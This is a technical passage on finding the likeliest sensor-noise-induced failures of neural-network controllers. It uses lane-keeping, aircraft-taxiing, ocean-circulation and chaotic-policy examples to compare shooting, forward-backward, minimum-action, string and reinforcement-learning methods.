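A small change to the lane-keeping policy shows how much the two formulations can differ. Suppose the policy still corrects a tenth of the offset it receives, but never moves the car by more than 5 centimetres in one step. It reaches this limit when the reading is half a metre from the centre.

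To the right of 0.5 metres the policy's output is constant, so its Jacobian is zero and the linearised equation has no noise, only a steady drift of 5 centimetres per step back towards the centre. Under that equation the car can never reach 1 metre, so the action is infinite. But the real policy responds to the reading, not the true offset. When the car is at 0.9, an error of −1.4 produces a reading of −0.5, and the policy steers 5 centimetres further right. The exact least-squares problem has a solution in which the last eleven steps are all 5 centimetres long and the errors grow in size from 0.95 to 1.45. Its action is 10.0, only slightly more than the 9.5 without the limit.

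Policies with discrete outputs are an extreme case. If a network either brakes or doesn't, its Jacobian is zero everywhere except at the decision boundary, where the output jumps. The smallest error that flips the decision is about as large as the distance from the true observation to that boundary. With normal noise of variance 1, this error adds about half the square of that distance to the path's action. The Jacobian at the true observation is zero whatever the distance, so it can't be used to estimate this amount.

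The exact action still isn't a reliable guide to how often the limited policy fails. The limit stops any single error from moving the car more than 5 centimetres, so one very large error can no longer make up for several that don't contribute to failure, and nearly all of the last readings must be wrong in the same direction. The least-squares exponent dominates the failure probability only when the errors are small compared with the range in which the policy responds, but here a typical error is twice the half-metre limit.

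Bouchet, Grafke and colleagues (2015), in *Large Deviations in Fast-Slow Systems*, treat the case where errors of fixed size act many times while the state moves slowly. For independent readings, their approach replaces the energy H from Hamilton's equations with

H(x, λ) = ln E[exp(λ · step)],

where the average E is over the possible errors and "step" is the resulting change in the state. Expanding this to second order in λ gives the mean step times λ plus half its variance times λ², which is the H of a stochastic differential equation. If the steps are normal, the expansion is exact. If they aren't, Bouchet and colleagues warn, the large deviations generally differ from those of any stochastic differential equation for the slow variable alone.

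The table gives the exponent that each method assigns to reaching 1 metre.

| Method | No steering limit | Limit of 5 cm per step |
|---|---|---|
| Least squared disturbance, exact steps | 9.5 | 10.0 |
| Stochastic equation with noise from the Jacobian | 10 | infinite |
| Stochastic equation with the true mean and variance of each step | 10 | 26 |
| Formula of Bouchet and colleagues | 10 | 21 |

The last row is the best guide to how often failure occurs. By that measure, the steering limit makes failure roughly 60,000 times rarer. The stochastic equation with the true mean and variance underestimates the probability of failure by a factor of about 200. When the car is near 1 metre, about 7% of its steps still go the full 5 centimetres to the right, while a normal distribution with the same mean and variance would put less than 1% that far out.

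### A theorem for degenerate, state-dependent noise

When linearisation is acceptable, the resulting equation has noise that is both degenerate and multiplicative. Most of the theory of the Onsager-Machlup functional excludes this combination. Wu, Chao and Duan (2026), in *Onsager—Machlup Theory and Transition Pathways for Degenerate Stochastic Systems with Multiplicative Noise*, derive the functional for systems of the form

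dX = g(X, Y) dt,  dY = f(X, Y) dt + σ(X, Y) dW.

The noise acts directly only on Y, which for the aircraft is the heading, so a path with finite action must satisfy Ẋ = g exactly. For the aircraft, this means that the offset X changes at the rate v sin θ. If σ doesn't depend on the state, the action of such a path is the ordinary Onsager-Machlup functional for Y alone, with a divergence that includes only derivatives with respect to Y.

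For state-dependent σ, Wu and colleagues change variables so that the noise becomes uniform. They look for a function Γ whose derivative with respect to Y is σ⁻¹. This amounts to measuring Y with a ruler whose marks are further apart where the noise is stronger. They apply the simpler formula in the new variable and convert the result back. When Y is a single number y and σ depends only on y, the integrand is

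½ [(ẏ − f + ½σσ′) / σ]² + ½ σ (f/σ − ½σ′)′.

The first bracket contains the ½σσ′ term that separates the Itô and Stratonovich conventions. The second term is the divergence of the drift in the new variable. If we multiply σ by √ε and let ε go to zero, both additions become negligible compared with the squared gap, and only the constraint on X still matters.

The change of variables isn't always possible. With one noisy component, Γ is an integral of 1/σ. With several, the entries of σ⁻¹ must be the partial derivatives of a single map, and there is no particular reason to expect a trained network to satisfy that condition. Wu and colleagues also require the path to stay where σ is invertible. In one of their examples, a damped mechanical system, the noise vanishes at certain positions, so they restrict the position to between 0.3 and 1.2. In another, a particle crosses between two wells with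 noise that depends on its speed, and simulated crossings fluctuate around the computed path.

The theorem assumes that f, σ and σ⁻¹ are bounded and have two bounded, continuous derivatives with respect to Y. Since σ contains the policy Jacobian, the policy itself needs three derivatives. The pendulum controller of Delecki and colleagues uses the smooth function tanh in its hidden layers, so it can meet this requirement. The taxiing network of Julian and colleagues cannot, because it consists of 32 rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output zero for a negative input and the input itself otherwise. The network's output is continuous and piecewise linear, but its Jacobian jumps wherever two linear pieces meet, and so does the strength of the effective noise.

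The policy with the steering limit violates the assumptions in two ways, because it has kinks where the derivatives don't exist and flat regions where σ has no inverse. Rounding off the kinks would restore the derivatives but wouldn't give σ an inverse in the flat regions. The policy's steps also wouldn't be normally distributed, and *Basic introduction to Freidlin-Wentzell theory* (2026) points out that the Onsager-Machlup approach applies only to Gaussian diffusions.

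Hill, Zanetell and Gemmer (2021), in *Most probable transition paths in piecewise-smooth stochastic differential equations*, study systems with additive noise whose drift jumps at a surface, as it would if a controller switched abruptly between two actions. They smooth the jump and study the minimum-action paths as the smoothing disappears. The limiting action is the usual one plus a term for any time the path spends sliding along the surface in places where the drift would carry it across, and several paths may minimise it. This result doesn't cover a ReLU policy under input noise, whose drift is continuous but whose noise strength jumps. The discrete least-squares problem needs neither theorem, because a least-squares failure exists whenever the physics is also continuous, the failure set includes its edge and some sequence of errors reaches the set. The policy's kinks may still slow the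 search for that failure.

### Cameras

The observations so far have been a few numbers, but the taxiing network receives an image of 128 pixels, so we need to specify how probable each wrong image is. The simplest model adds independent normal noise to every pixel. Most of this noise cancels out. If all pixels had equal influence on the steering, independent errors would change it only about an eleventh as much as errors of the same typical size that all pushed it the same way. The likeliest failure under this model therefore consists of faint patterns of aligned errors that look like an attack on the network.

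To make the search manageable, Julian and colleagues considered only the most misleading pattern for each pixel limit and gave it a normal density that depends only on that limit. The 26-image failure at a 2.8% limit has a log-likelihood of −125.8. At 4%, they found a failure after 11 images, with a log-likelihood of −98.1. These values rank failures by the attack strength they require. Under independent pixel noise with the same spread, a pattern that changed all 128 pixels by the full limit would have an exponent 128 times larger.

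Pixel noise also leaves out likely problems on a real runway, such as the lighting and skid marks mentioned in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*. The paper instead trains a generative network to produce a runway image from the aircraft's offset, its heading and two latent variables, which stand for everything else that varies. Joining this generator to the controller gives a single network with four inputs. The disturbance at each step is now two numbers instead of 128, and the noise gain is the derivative of the steering with respect to those two.

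The latent variables in that work are uniform between −1 and 1, which suits its aim of proving that no image from the generator can steer the aircraft off the runway. But a uniform distribution gives all latent sequences of the same length the same density, so a search for the likeliest failure couldn't rank failures of equal length. With normally distributed latent variables, the action would again be half a sum of squares. Drawing new values independently for every image would still be unrealistic, because the variables are meant to capture features like the visibility of the centreline dashes, which changes in a regular way as the aircraft moves.

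*Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) states that there is no established way to model mathematically the range of images a system might meet. The image generator for the taxiing aircraft learned from 10,000 simulated pictures of one 200-metre stretch of runway. Its designers check it by measuring how far each training picture is from the nearest image it can produce, which tests it only against that stretch. If a wet runway produces images that no latent values can reproduce, any failure those images cause has infinite action under the model, however often the runway is wet.

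## Shooting methods and their trouble with stable and chaotic loops

A shooting method guesses the starting co-state, which the boundary conditions leave open, integrates Hamilton's equations forward, and uses the miss at the far end to correct the guess, much as a gunner corrects the aim after seeing where a shell lands. (In transition path sampling, "shooting" means something else, namely perturbing a point on an existing path and simulating a new path from there.)

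### Single shooting

For a path of fixed duration, the basic version that Forgoston and Moore describe has five steps:

1. Fix the starting state in the benign regime and the number of time steps.
2. Guess the initial co-state.
3. Integrate both of Hamilton's equations forward to the end.
4. Measure the miss, the difference between the final state and the target.
5. Estimate how the miss responds to a small change in each component of the guess, solve for the change that would remove it (Newton's method), and return to step 3 until the miss is small enough.

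The target can be a set of states instead of a single state. If the taxiing aircraft fails at an offset of 10 metres whatever its heading, the heading's co-state must be zero at the end. This condition replaces the one that would have fixed the final heading, so there are still as many conditions as unknowns.

In the running example the equations are

λₖ₊₁ = λₖ / 0.9,  xₖ₊₁ = 0.9 xₖ + 0.01 λₖ₊₁,

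and the camera error at step k is −0.1 λₖ₊₁. Suppose the car starts at the lane centre and must reach 1 metre in 50 steps. A first guess of λ₀ = 1 takes it to 10.2 metres. Because the final offset is proportional to the guess, Newton's method finds the correct value, about 0.098, in a single correction. The camera errors then grow in size from 0.011 to 1.9, in agreement with the solution by hand.

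With a nonlinear policy, the final offset is no longer proportional to the guess, and Newton's method is reliable only if the first guess is very good. This is because an error in the guess grows by a factor of 1/0.9 per step, as the co-state does, or about 194 over 50 steps. A guess that is wrong by 0.1 makes the final co-state wrong by 19.4, when the correct value is 19, and moves the final position by about a metre, which is the whole distance to failure.

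The growth comes from the loop's stability, so the better a controller suppresses disturbances, the harder it is to find its likeliest failure by single shooting. Kraut and Grebogi show in *Escaping from nonhyperbolic chaotic attractors* that, in systems that move in steps, each step multiplies the co-state by the inverse of the transposed Jacobian of the noise-free motion. Whatever shrinks in the state therefore grows in the co-state. A policy that corrected half the offset at each step would recover much faster than the one in the example, but an error in the guess would double every step and grow about 10¹⁵-fold in 50 steps.

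With several state variables, each direction has its own growth factor. If one variable loses a tenth of its value per step and another loses half, Newton's method has to correct errors that grow 194-fold and 10¹⁵-fold over 50 steps. *Quantum instanton approach to metastable collective spin systems* (2026) compared shooting with a method that adjusts the whole path at once, on problems with two state variables. Shooting did worse when the noise-free state returned to rest without spiralling, especially if its two decay rates were far apart. Shooting did better when the state spiralled in, because both variables then decay at the same rate and the search for a starting condition reduces to a single angle.

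Li, Duan and Liu (2020), in *A Machine Learning Framework for Computing the Most Probable Paths*, add that it is hard to know which component of the initial co-state to adjust in a high-dimensional system. They train a neural network to predict a suitable co-state for each endpoint.

### The failure at horizon 3

Shooting can fail even with one state variable. Huang and colleagues used it to find the Onsager-Machlup path from −1 to 1 in the double well with σ = 1. They guessed the initial velocity, which equals the co-state at x = −1 because the drift there is zero. They used time steps of 0.001 and stopped when the path ended within 0.001 of the target. Shooting gave actions of 4.02, 2.01 and 1.29 for durations of 0.5, 1 and 1.5, but diverged for a duration of 3. The approximate first-order equation they propose as an alternative gave an action of 0.63 for that duration and came within about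 7% of the shooting results for the three shorter ones.

They attribute the divergence to an unsuitable initial velocity. The Euler-Lagrange equation for this problem,

ẍ = (x − x³)(1 − 3x²) − 3x,

shows how little room there is for error. Far from the wells, the right-hand side grows like 3x⁵, so a path that goes too far out reaches infinity in a finite time. From x = −1, any initial speed above about 1.13, in either direction, eventually has this result. For a duration of 0.5 it doesn't matter, because the correct speed is about 3.7 and the path arrives at x = 1 well before it would run away. For a duration of 3 the correct speed is below 1.13. A guess of 2 sends the path to infinity after about 1.4 units of time, so there is no final state from which Newton's method could compute a correction.

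### Multiple shooting

One remedy is multiple shooting, which cuts the run into pieces and guesses the state and co-state at the start of each. It then integrates the pieces separately and uses Newton's method to close all the gaps between them simultaneously. If we cut the 50 steps of the running example into five pieces, an error grows only 2.9-fold within a piece, but each joint adds two unknowns per state variable, a state value and a co-state value.

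Hiruta, Yasuda and Ishimoto (2026), in *Most probable path and invariant sets in noise-induced transition to turbulence*, turned to multiple shooting because single shooting became too sensitive over long durations. They studied a two-variable model of a fluid that can switch between smooth and turbulent flow. To get a good first guess, they started with a very short duration, for which the noise must supply nearly all the motion and the path is close to a straight line at constant speed whatever the drift. They then lengthened the duration gradually, using each solution as the first guess for the next. The same procedure might well have worked for the double well, where the path for a duration of 1.5 could have been the first guess for a slightly longer one.

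To check that their solutions had the least action, Hiruta and colleagues also trained a neural network to minimise the action directly, and the two methods agreed. The paths crossed the boundary between the two kinds of flow at nearly the same point for every duration they tried.

Shooting is awkward if the policy is a ReLU network. The co-state equation contains the policy's first derivatives, so Newton's method needs the second derivatives. In a ReLU network, these are zero inside each linear piece and undefined where two pieces meet, so the Newton correction ignores the jumps in the policy's Jacobian.

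### Running the co-state backward

Errors in the co-state grow only when one integrates it forward in time. In the running example, each backward step multiplies the co-state by 0.9, so errors die out. Grafke and Vanden-Eijnden therefore prescribe the final co-state instead of the final state, so the state has one condition at the start and the co-state has one at the end. Each iteration of this forward-backward scheme runs the loop forward with the current noise and stores the states. It then runs the co-state backward along the stored states and computes new noise from the result.

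With a final co-state of 19, the backward pass in the running example gives the errors found earlier by hand, and the next forward pass takes the car to 1 metre. One round is enough because the co-state of a linear loop does not depend on the path. In a nonlinear loop, the co-state depends on the path, so the two passes have to alternate until their results agree.

The scheme is a form of gradient descent whose objective is the action minus a reward for ending close to failure. The backward pass is backpropagation, the usual way to compute gradients in neural networks, applied to the entire simulated run. In the running example, the derivative of this objective with respect to the error nₖ is nₖ + 0.1 λₖ₊₁. Subtracting it from nₖ gives −0.1 λₖ₊₁, which is the new error that the scheme computes, so each iteration is a gradient step of length 1. Grafke and Vanden-Eijnden warn that this length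 is rarely safe, and that one almost always has to choose a suitable length at each iteration. The backward pass also needs the states from the whole forward run. If memory is short, one can store only some of them and recompute the rest.

The disadvantage is that one can no longer choose the endpoint. A final co-state of 10 takes the car to only 0.53 metres. One can adjust the co-state during the iteration, but some endpoints still cannot be reached. In the double well, the co-state peaks partway up the slope, so each value below the peak occurs at two points on the slope. A minimisation converges to the lower point and never ends near the ridge.

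A penalty on the distance to the target avoids this problem. Chen, Gao and colleagues (*Detecting the Most Probable High Dimensional Transition Pathway*, 2023) use the squared distance divided by one plus the squared distance, and take the final co-state from the slope of this penalty. The penalty never exceeds 1, so it would need a large weight for the lane-keeping loop, whose least action is 9.5. Otherwise, the path that minimises the action plus the penalty would hardly leave the lane centre.

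For a trained policy, the forward-backward scheme is usually the most practical of these methods, because software can differentiate the simulator and the network together. Kinks in the policy still cause trouble. When steering is limited to 5 centimetres per step, each of the last eleven readings in the likeliest failure lies exactly where the policy reaches that limit. If a reading is slightly less extreme, a gradient step makes its error larger. If it is slightly more extreme, the policy's Jacobian is zero and a gradient step makes the error smaller. With a fixed step length, the errors therefore jump back and forth across the limit.

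### Trained policies with chaotic dynamics

Backward integration is safe as long as small disturbances die out in the noise-free loop, which not every trained policy ensures. The standard measure of whether they do is the largest Lyapunov exponent, Λ. If two noise-free runs start a tiny distance d apart, they are roughly d × exp(Λt) apart after t steps. In the running example, Λ is ln 0.9, or about −0.105. A loop has one exponent for each state variable. When the largest is positive but the sum of all of them is negative, the loop is chaotic, and nearby runs separate exponentially but stay within a bounded set of states called a chaotic attractor.

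In *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Young and Pugeault (2024) estimated these exponents for policies trained with three algorithms (Soft Actor-Critic, TD3 and Dreamer V3) on seven simulated tasks, with three training runs for each combination. They followed small perturbations for 1,000 steps from 20 starting states. On the three simplest tasks, which involve pushing a point mass or balancing a pole on a cart, Soft Actor-Critic and TD3 gave negative exponents and Dreamer V3 gave small positive ones. On the four tasks with a walking or running robot, which has 18 state variables, all three algorithms produced chaos. With a controller that did nothing, the largest exponent was zero on every task, so the chaos came from the policies.

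Young and Pugeault changed only the initial torso angle of a walking robot, by 0.0005 degrees. After about 50 steps the runs were clearly different, and their total scores differed too. Most of the chaotic policies still scored well on average, so a robot can walk competently even when no one can predict its joint positions 200 steps ahead.

### Exploding gradients

For Dreamer V3 on the walking task, the exponent was 0.16. A small difference therefore grows about 3,200-fold in 50 steps and would grow by a factor of 10⁷⁰ in 1,000 if nothing limited it. The backward pass multiplies the co-state by the same Jacobians, transposed and in reverse order, so the gradient with respect to an early sensor error can be equally large. The gradient is correct, but it predicts the outcome only for changes of around 10⁻⁷⁰ or less, so after a gradient step of any practical size, the run ends somewhere unrelated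 to the prediction.

A chaotic loop amplifies errors in the co-state whether one integrates backward or forward. Forward integration amplifies them because the Lyapunov exponents have a negative sum, so some directions must contract, and the co-state grows along those directions.

*Fractal Landscapes in Policy Optimization* (Wang, Herbert and Gao, 2023) proves a related result about training. It considers the total cost of an infinite run, with a discount factor γ below 1 that reduces the weight of each later step. If Λ is greater than −ln γ, small differences between runs grow faster than the discount reduces them. The total cost may then have no derivative, and its plot against the policy's parameters can be a fractal, rough at every scale. The theorem guarantees only that a parameter change of size δ alters the cost by at most a constant times δ^(−ln γ/Λ). With γ = 0.99 and Λ = 0.16, the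 exponent is about 0.06, so halving δ lowers the bound by only about 4%.

This theorem does not cover a search for the likeliest failure over a fixed number of steps. Wang and colleagues note that the objective is smooth if the run is finite and the dynamics are differentiable. But over hundreds of steps in a strongly chaotic loop, the objective can have slopes of 10⁷⁰, which make it no easier to minimise than a fractal. Kraut and Grebogi describe the same difficulty for escape paths, where the action fluctuates wildly and has many local minima.

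### Making the loop less chaotic

Young and Pugeault also tried to remove the chaos during training. Dreamer V3 learns a probabilistic model of its surroundings and uses it to simulate future runs. They simulated three futures from the same state and added the variance between them to the training loss, to encourage the policy to keep them close together. The exponent fell in six of the seven tasks but became negative only for the point mass, and in the pole swing-up task it rose from 0.015 to 0.024. For the walking robot it fell from 0.161 to 0.141, at which a small difference still grows more than 1,000-fold in 50 steps. The modified policies did tolerate noise better. With random errors in every observation, they scored higher than the originals in four of the six tasks tested and about the same in the other two.

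A later method, *GIFT* (Young and Pugeault, 2026), had a much larger effect. It records 128 runs of a trained policy, selects the one with the highest score, and continues training with a new reward for staying close to that run and moving along it at the same pace. This reward covers every observed variable, whereas the original reward for a walking humanoid depended only on the height, angle and speed of its torso. For a humanoid trained with Soft Actor-Critic, the exponent fell from 0.19 to 0.0034, and the average score rose slightly, from 920 to 940. Over 1,000 steps, the new exponent gives about 30-fold growth, which backpropagation can handle, instead of 10⁸³-fold.

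The exponents remained positive in all six tasks, though the lowest, 0.0034, is close to the zero expected of a perfectly repeating gait. The results were less clear for a second training algorithm, PPO. For one walking robot, the exponent rose from 0.046 to 0.053, which is within the reported uncertainty. PPO's humanoids had low exponents from the start, but they scored below 100 out of about 1,000, so those exponents come from robots that had never learned the task.

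The original Soft Actor-Critic humanoid sometimes fell over even though the experiment added no sensor noise. If the loop fails on its own from a given starting state, the least action from that state is zero and there is no likeliest disturbance to find. Long noise-free runs from many starting states should therefore come before any minimum-action computation, to check that the loop does not fail without noise.

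### No single starting point

So far the path has started from a known point. If the benign regime is a repeating gait, the disturbance could begin to build up at any phase of the stride, so the best phase must also be found. *Most probable escape paths in periodically driven nonlinear oscillators* (2022) searches over starting conditions around such a cycle and finds that the action is discontinuous in the starting condition, with several local minima at the bottoms of "cliffs". A method that follows the slope can therefore easily stop at the wrong minimum.

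On a chaotic attractor, the path can start from infinitely many points, none of them at rest. The quasipotential still makes sense because the least action needed to reach failure is the same from all of them. Given enough time, the loop can get from almost any point of the attractor to near any other with hardly any noise. Kraut and Grebogi therefore keep the exponential law for the mean time to escape. However, the theory no longer determines where the path leaves the attractor.

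Earlier researchers had looked for that place by running long random simulations and examining the escapes. Kraut and Grebogi instead compute it from the noise-free motion. Most chaotic attractors have points where the directions of stretching and contraction coincide, and the dynamics amplify noise most strongly near these points. They start the path a few steps before whichever of these points is closest to the edge of the attractor's basin, and search over the initial co-state. In the Hénon map, a standard chaotic system with two variables, nearly all the action fell on a single step close to that point. The path agreed for about 15 steps with an escape from a simulation of 2.5 × 10¹² steps. Starting five steps before the point instead of ten gave the same path.

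This suggests that, for a chaotic robot, one could record states from a long noise-free run, search from each over a horizon short enough for gradients to remain usable, and keep the failure with the smallest action. The result would be an upper bound on the least action, since a better starting state might lie between the recorded ones. Kraut and Grebogi's shortcut is harder to transfer. It requires the geometry of the stretching and contracting directions, which is manageable in a plane but much harder with 18 state variables, and their noise acts directly on the state instead of through a policy.

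The minimum-action path can also cross a chaotic region. Zhou and E (2010), in *Study of Noise-Induced Transitions in the Lorenz System*, computed the path between two stable fixed points of the Lorenz equations, a three-variable model known for its chaos. They minimised the action over the whole path because shooting would have meant searching all possible starting conditions without knowing where the path leaves the first basin. At one parameter setting, the path spirals out to an unstable cycle, crosses a chaotic region, passes through a saddle point and settles at the other fixed point. When Zhou and E changed the duration and the number of grid points, the path still passed through the same cycle and saddle, but the point where it left the most irregular part of the region moved considerably. For a controller with similar dynamics, one could trust the few states that every computed path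 passes through, but not the exact sequence of sensor errors between them.

There may also be several equally good paths. *Noise-induced failures of chaos stabilization* studies hand-designed controllers that hold a chaotic system at a fixed point, and looks for the noise most likely to make them fail. For one controller, the boundary-value problem had four solutions with nearly the same action, and simulated failures did not show that any one was more likely than the others.

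## Methods that adjust the whole path at once

Shooting builds a path from its starting values, so an error in one of them can make the rest of the path wrong. Whole-path methods instead start with a complete path from the benign regime to the failure set, however implausible, and adjust it until its action stops decreasing.

### The minimum action method

The basic version has three steps: cut the path into short pieces, hold its ends fixed, and move the points in between down the gradient of the action. In the lane-keeping example with 50 steps, the ends are x₀ = 0 and x₅₀ = 1, and the unknowns are the 49 offsets between them. The camera error that takes the car from xₖ to xₖ₊₁ is 9xₖ − 10xₖ₊₁, so the action is

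½ Σ (10xₖ₊₁ − 9xₖ)².

A straight line from 0 to 1 has an action of 14.0, and the minimum is 9.5. The derivative of the action with respect to xₖ is 181xₖ − 90(xₖ₋₁ + xₖ₊₁), which depends only on xₖ and its two neighbours. This avoids the problem in shooting, where a bad guess at one step grows 194-fold by the end of the path.

However, corrections spread slowly along the path, so gradient descent with the best fixed step length needs about 900 iterations to shrink the error a thousandfold. Newton's method finds the answer in one step by solving 49 linear equations. For nonlinear problems, Grafke and Vanden-Eijnden also mention quasi-Newton methods, which estimate the second derivatives from successive gradients.

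A trained policy complicates this scheme. Moving a state changes the control that the policy has to output, so the method must find the smallest sensor error that produces that output. A formula gives this error for a single reading and a linear policy, but a 128-pixel image requires a separate search at every step. Some trial paths can't be produced by any sensor error. For example, if a path requires the taxiing aircraft to slide sideways, the path's action is infinite and has no gradient to follow.

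### Measuring along the curve instead of in time

The minimum action method requires a duration, but the best duration is often infinite. In the continuous version of the lane-keeping example, the least action for a duration T is 10/(1 − exp(−0.2T)). This is 11.6 for T = 10 and 10.2 for T = 20, and it approaches 10 as T grows but doesn't reach it at any finite T. As in the double well, the best path leaves the fixed point infinitely slowly. If T is very large, an evenly spaced time grid wastes most of its points on this slow departure.

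The geometric minimum action method avoids the problem by working out the best speed in advance. Suppose the path crosses a short piece Δφ in time h. With uniform noise of strength 1, this adds |Δφ − bh|²/2h to the action. The best h is |Δφ|/|b|, so the path should move exactly as fast as the drift would at that place, though usually in another direction. Substituting this h gives a cost of |Δφ||b| − Δφ·b, which no longer contains time. For general noise, the action of a whole curve is

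S = ∫ ( |φ′|ₐ |b|ₐ − φ′·a⁻¹b ) ds,

where s measures distance along the curve, φ′ is the derivative with respect to s, and |v|ₐ stands for √(v·a⁻¹v). At a fixed point |b| is zero, so the path takes forever to leave but adds nothing to the action. In the lane-keeping example the integrand is 20x, and its integral from 0 to 1 is 10, the exact value for unlimited time.

Grafke and Vanden-Eijnden give a simplified algorithm:

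1. Draw a first curve between the endpoints and space the points evenly along it.
2. At each point compute μ = |φ′|ₐ/|b|ₐ, which is the time spent per unit of s, and the co-state λ = a⁻¹(φ′/μ − b).
3. Move each interior point in proportion to λ′/μ + (∇b)ᵀλ, the amount by which the co-state equation fails to hold there.
4. Space the points evenly again.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the curve stops moving.

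Dividing by μ in step 3 lets the iteration converge properly near fixed points, where μ becomes infinite. For non-Gaussian noise, the same scheme works with a different energy H, but step 2 must then search numerically for the co-state at each point.

A controller that reads its camera at fixed intervals cannot follow a path at whatever speed gives the least action, so a method that uses the exact steps must lengthen the horizon until the action stops falling. In the lane-keeping example, the least action is 10.8 for 10 steps, 9.64 for 20 and 9.50 for 50.

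### When the string method suffices

In a landscape with uniform noise, such as the double well, the most likely path up is a path of descent in reverse, so it can be found without computing an action or a co-state. The string method, which needs the drift but not its derivatives, moves every point of a curve downhill for a short time, spaces the points evenly again, and repeats. The curve settles into a route that is parallel to the slope everywhere, and the height of its highest point gives the action.

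Grafke and Vanden-Eijnden extend this to all systems in detailed balance, whose random motion is statistically the same forwards and backwards in time. Controllers rarely belong to this class. Grafke and Vanden-Eijnden also study a system outside it, a six-variable model of the atmosphere with two stable wind patterns. The minimum-action paths from one pattern to the other and back pass through the same saddle point, but neither is the reverse of the other.

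### Fixing the end while searching over disturbances

Minimising over the disturbances avoids paths the system cannot follow, but it does not ensure that the path ends in failure. With a moderate penalty on the distance to failure, the path still stops short, and a very heavy penalty makes the minimisation slow.

The augmented Lagrangian method combines a moderate penalty with a multiplier that it adjusts after each minimisation. In the lane-keeping example, suppose the penalty is 9.5 times the squared distance to the 1-metre line and the multiplier starts at zero. The first minimisation gives a path that reaches 0.5 metres. The method then adds 19 times the remaining distance to the multiplier and minimises again, which gives a path that reaches 0.75 metres, then 0.875, and so on. The multiplier approaches the correct final co-state, 19, without anyone needing to know that value beforehand.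 Each minimisation can use the forward and backward passes described earlier, adjusting the whole noise history between passes.

### A case with ten thousand variables

This approach works on problems far larger than the textbook ones. *Most Likely Noise-Induced Overturning Circulation Collapse in a 2D Boussinesq Fluid Model* (Soons, Grafke and Dijkstra, 2024) applies it to a model of a vertical slice through the Atlantic. The model tracks temperature, salinity and the rotation of the water on a grid of 41 by 81 points, so its state has about 10,000 numbers. Random rain and evaporation change only the salinity near the surface, through 14 independent noise sources. Over the 2,000 time steps of the search, a complete path contains about 20 million numbers, while the noise contains only 28,000.

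On the path they found, the noise first freshens the water in the south, which makes the northern circulation about a tenth stronger than normal, and then adds salt there. This pattern occurs three times, most strongly the last time. Salt from one pulse sinks, travels along the bottom and rises in the south just as the next pulse arrives, so several moderate disturbances have the same effect as one large and much less likely one. Once a second circulation cell has formed, the noise stops and the old circulation collapses on its own. A learned controller could fail in a similar way if sensor errors first pushed it away from the failure set and its own correction then helped build up a swing. An alarm triggered only by movement towards failure would go off late.

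Soons and colleagues checked the path by simulating random transitions on a coarser grid, 55 with one noise strength and 10 with a weaker one. In plots of salinity or circulation strength, the path ran through the middle of these transitions. Temperatures scattered widely around it, though less with the weaker noise. With the weaker noise, a collapse within the time allowed had a probability of roughly one in a thousand, and they considered it unfeasible to simulate anything rarer. They estimate that the real ocean's noise variance is at least 35 times lower than that of the weaker noise, so the comparison supports the path but doesn't test it at a realistic noise level.

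The transition from smooth to turbulent flow is a harder case. The January 2026 study by Hiruta and colleagues uses a two-variable model, so it is evidence about the mechanism but not about scaling. Its paths cross the boundary between the two kinds of flow away from the edge state, the saddle point on that boundary. For every duration and noise strength they tried, the action for becoming turbulent was lower than for becoming smooth again. They also found a quick way to predict where a long path will pause, which needs no path search even in a large system. Resting at a state x adds ½|b|² + (ε/2) div b to the Onsager-Machlup action per unit of time, so resting adds the least action where this sum is smallest. With strong noise, that place was near the turbulent fixed point but not on it, and long paths in both directions paused there.

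In *Does rare, noise-induced, bypass transition in plane Couette flow bypass instantons?*, Rolland (2024) studied three-dimensional flow between two moving walls. He sampled rare transitions by repeatedly copying the simulations that had come closest to turbulence, rather than by minimising an action. He notes that action minimisation in a related channel flow can be extremely complex and had produced only paths to a simple type of wave. His sampled transitions did not pass near the saddle point that a minimum-action path would be expected to visit.

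### Neural networks as path solvers

A neural network can represent the path itself. Hiruta and colleagues checked their shooting results with a small network that takes a time as input and returns the state and co-state at that time. They multiplied part of its output by a sine that is zero at both ends, so that every candidate path had the correct endpoints. They first trained the network to minimise the action, then gradually shifted to minimising the error in Hamilton's equations. This method gives a smooth path without a time grid, but it is still a local search, with network weights as the unknowns instead of states. The advantage of the network mentioned earlier, which predicts the missing initial co-state, is that after training it gives a starting value for many endpoints.

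Chen and colleagues derive a forward-backward scheme from Pontryagin's maximum principle, a condition that every optimal control must satisfy. Their scheme also requires the derivatives of the drift.

Guo, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning in Finite-Horizon to Explore the Most Probable Transition Pathway*, replace the co-state with reinforcement learning. An agent chooses the push at each step and is penalized by half the square of that push plus half the divergence of the drift. Ordinary reinforcement learning has no natural way to require that a run reach a given place at a given time, so Guo and colleagues use the current agent at every step to predict where the run will end, and add the predicted distance from the target to the training loss.

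### Reinforcement learning from short runs

Lin, Zhong and Ren (2024), in *Computing Transition Pathways for the Study of Rare Events*, present the method that needs the least from the simulator. Their agent moves through the state space in hops of equal length, choosing only the direction. The penalty for each hop is twice the geometric action |Δφ||b| − Δφ·b. They estimate b by starting several short simulations at the hop's midpoint and averaging the velocities. One network learns the smallest remaining penalty from each state and direction, and a second learns which direction achieves it.

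Because the agent explores, it depends less on a first guess. In a two-dimensional landscape with two routes, over barriers of height 1 and 2, the string method started from random straight lines and found the lower route in 11 of 20 runs, while the agent found it in all 20. In a ten-dimensional landscape, the agent's path differed from the reference by about 2%, although eight of the ten dimensions were simple bowls with no transition. The largest test in *Computing Transition Pathways for the Study of Rare Events* was a cluster of seven particles in a plane.

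All these systems have a landscape, and during training the agent followed the true downhill force a third of the time, so the tests did use the systems' equations. In the conference abstract *Estimating Most Probable AMOC Collapse and Recovery Pathways Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Guardamagna and Dijkstra (2026) report that an adapted version works without the equations. In a model that divides the ocean into a few boxes, it found collapse and recovery paths comparable to those from action minimisation. They also describe it as feasible in a more complex ocean model.

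This method is hard to apply to a controller because the agent can move to any neighbouring state, including ones the noise can't push the system into. In the taxiing aircraft, for example, the noise can't push the system in every direction. Letting the agent choose sensor errors instead would fix this and make the method similar to adaptive stress testing.

The methods differ in what they adjust and in what the simulator has to supply.

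| Method | What it adjusts | What it needs from the simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum action | States along the path | Drift, its Jacobian and the noise covariance |
| Geometric minimum action | Shape of the curve | The same, in continuous time |
| String | Shape of the curve | Drift only, if it is a downhill slope |
| Augmented Lagrangian | Disturbances | Gradients through a complete run |
| Path network of Hiruta and colleagues | Network weights | Drift and its Jacobian |
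| Agent of Guo and colleagues | Rule for choosing pushes | A model to step forward, and the drift's divergence |
| Agent of Lin and colleagues | Rule for choosing directions | Short runs from chosen states |
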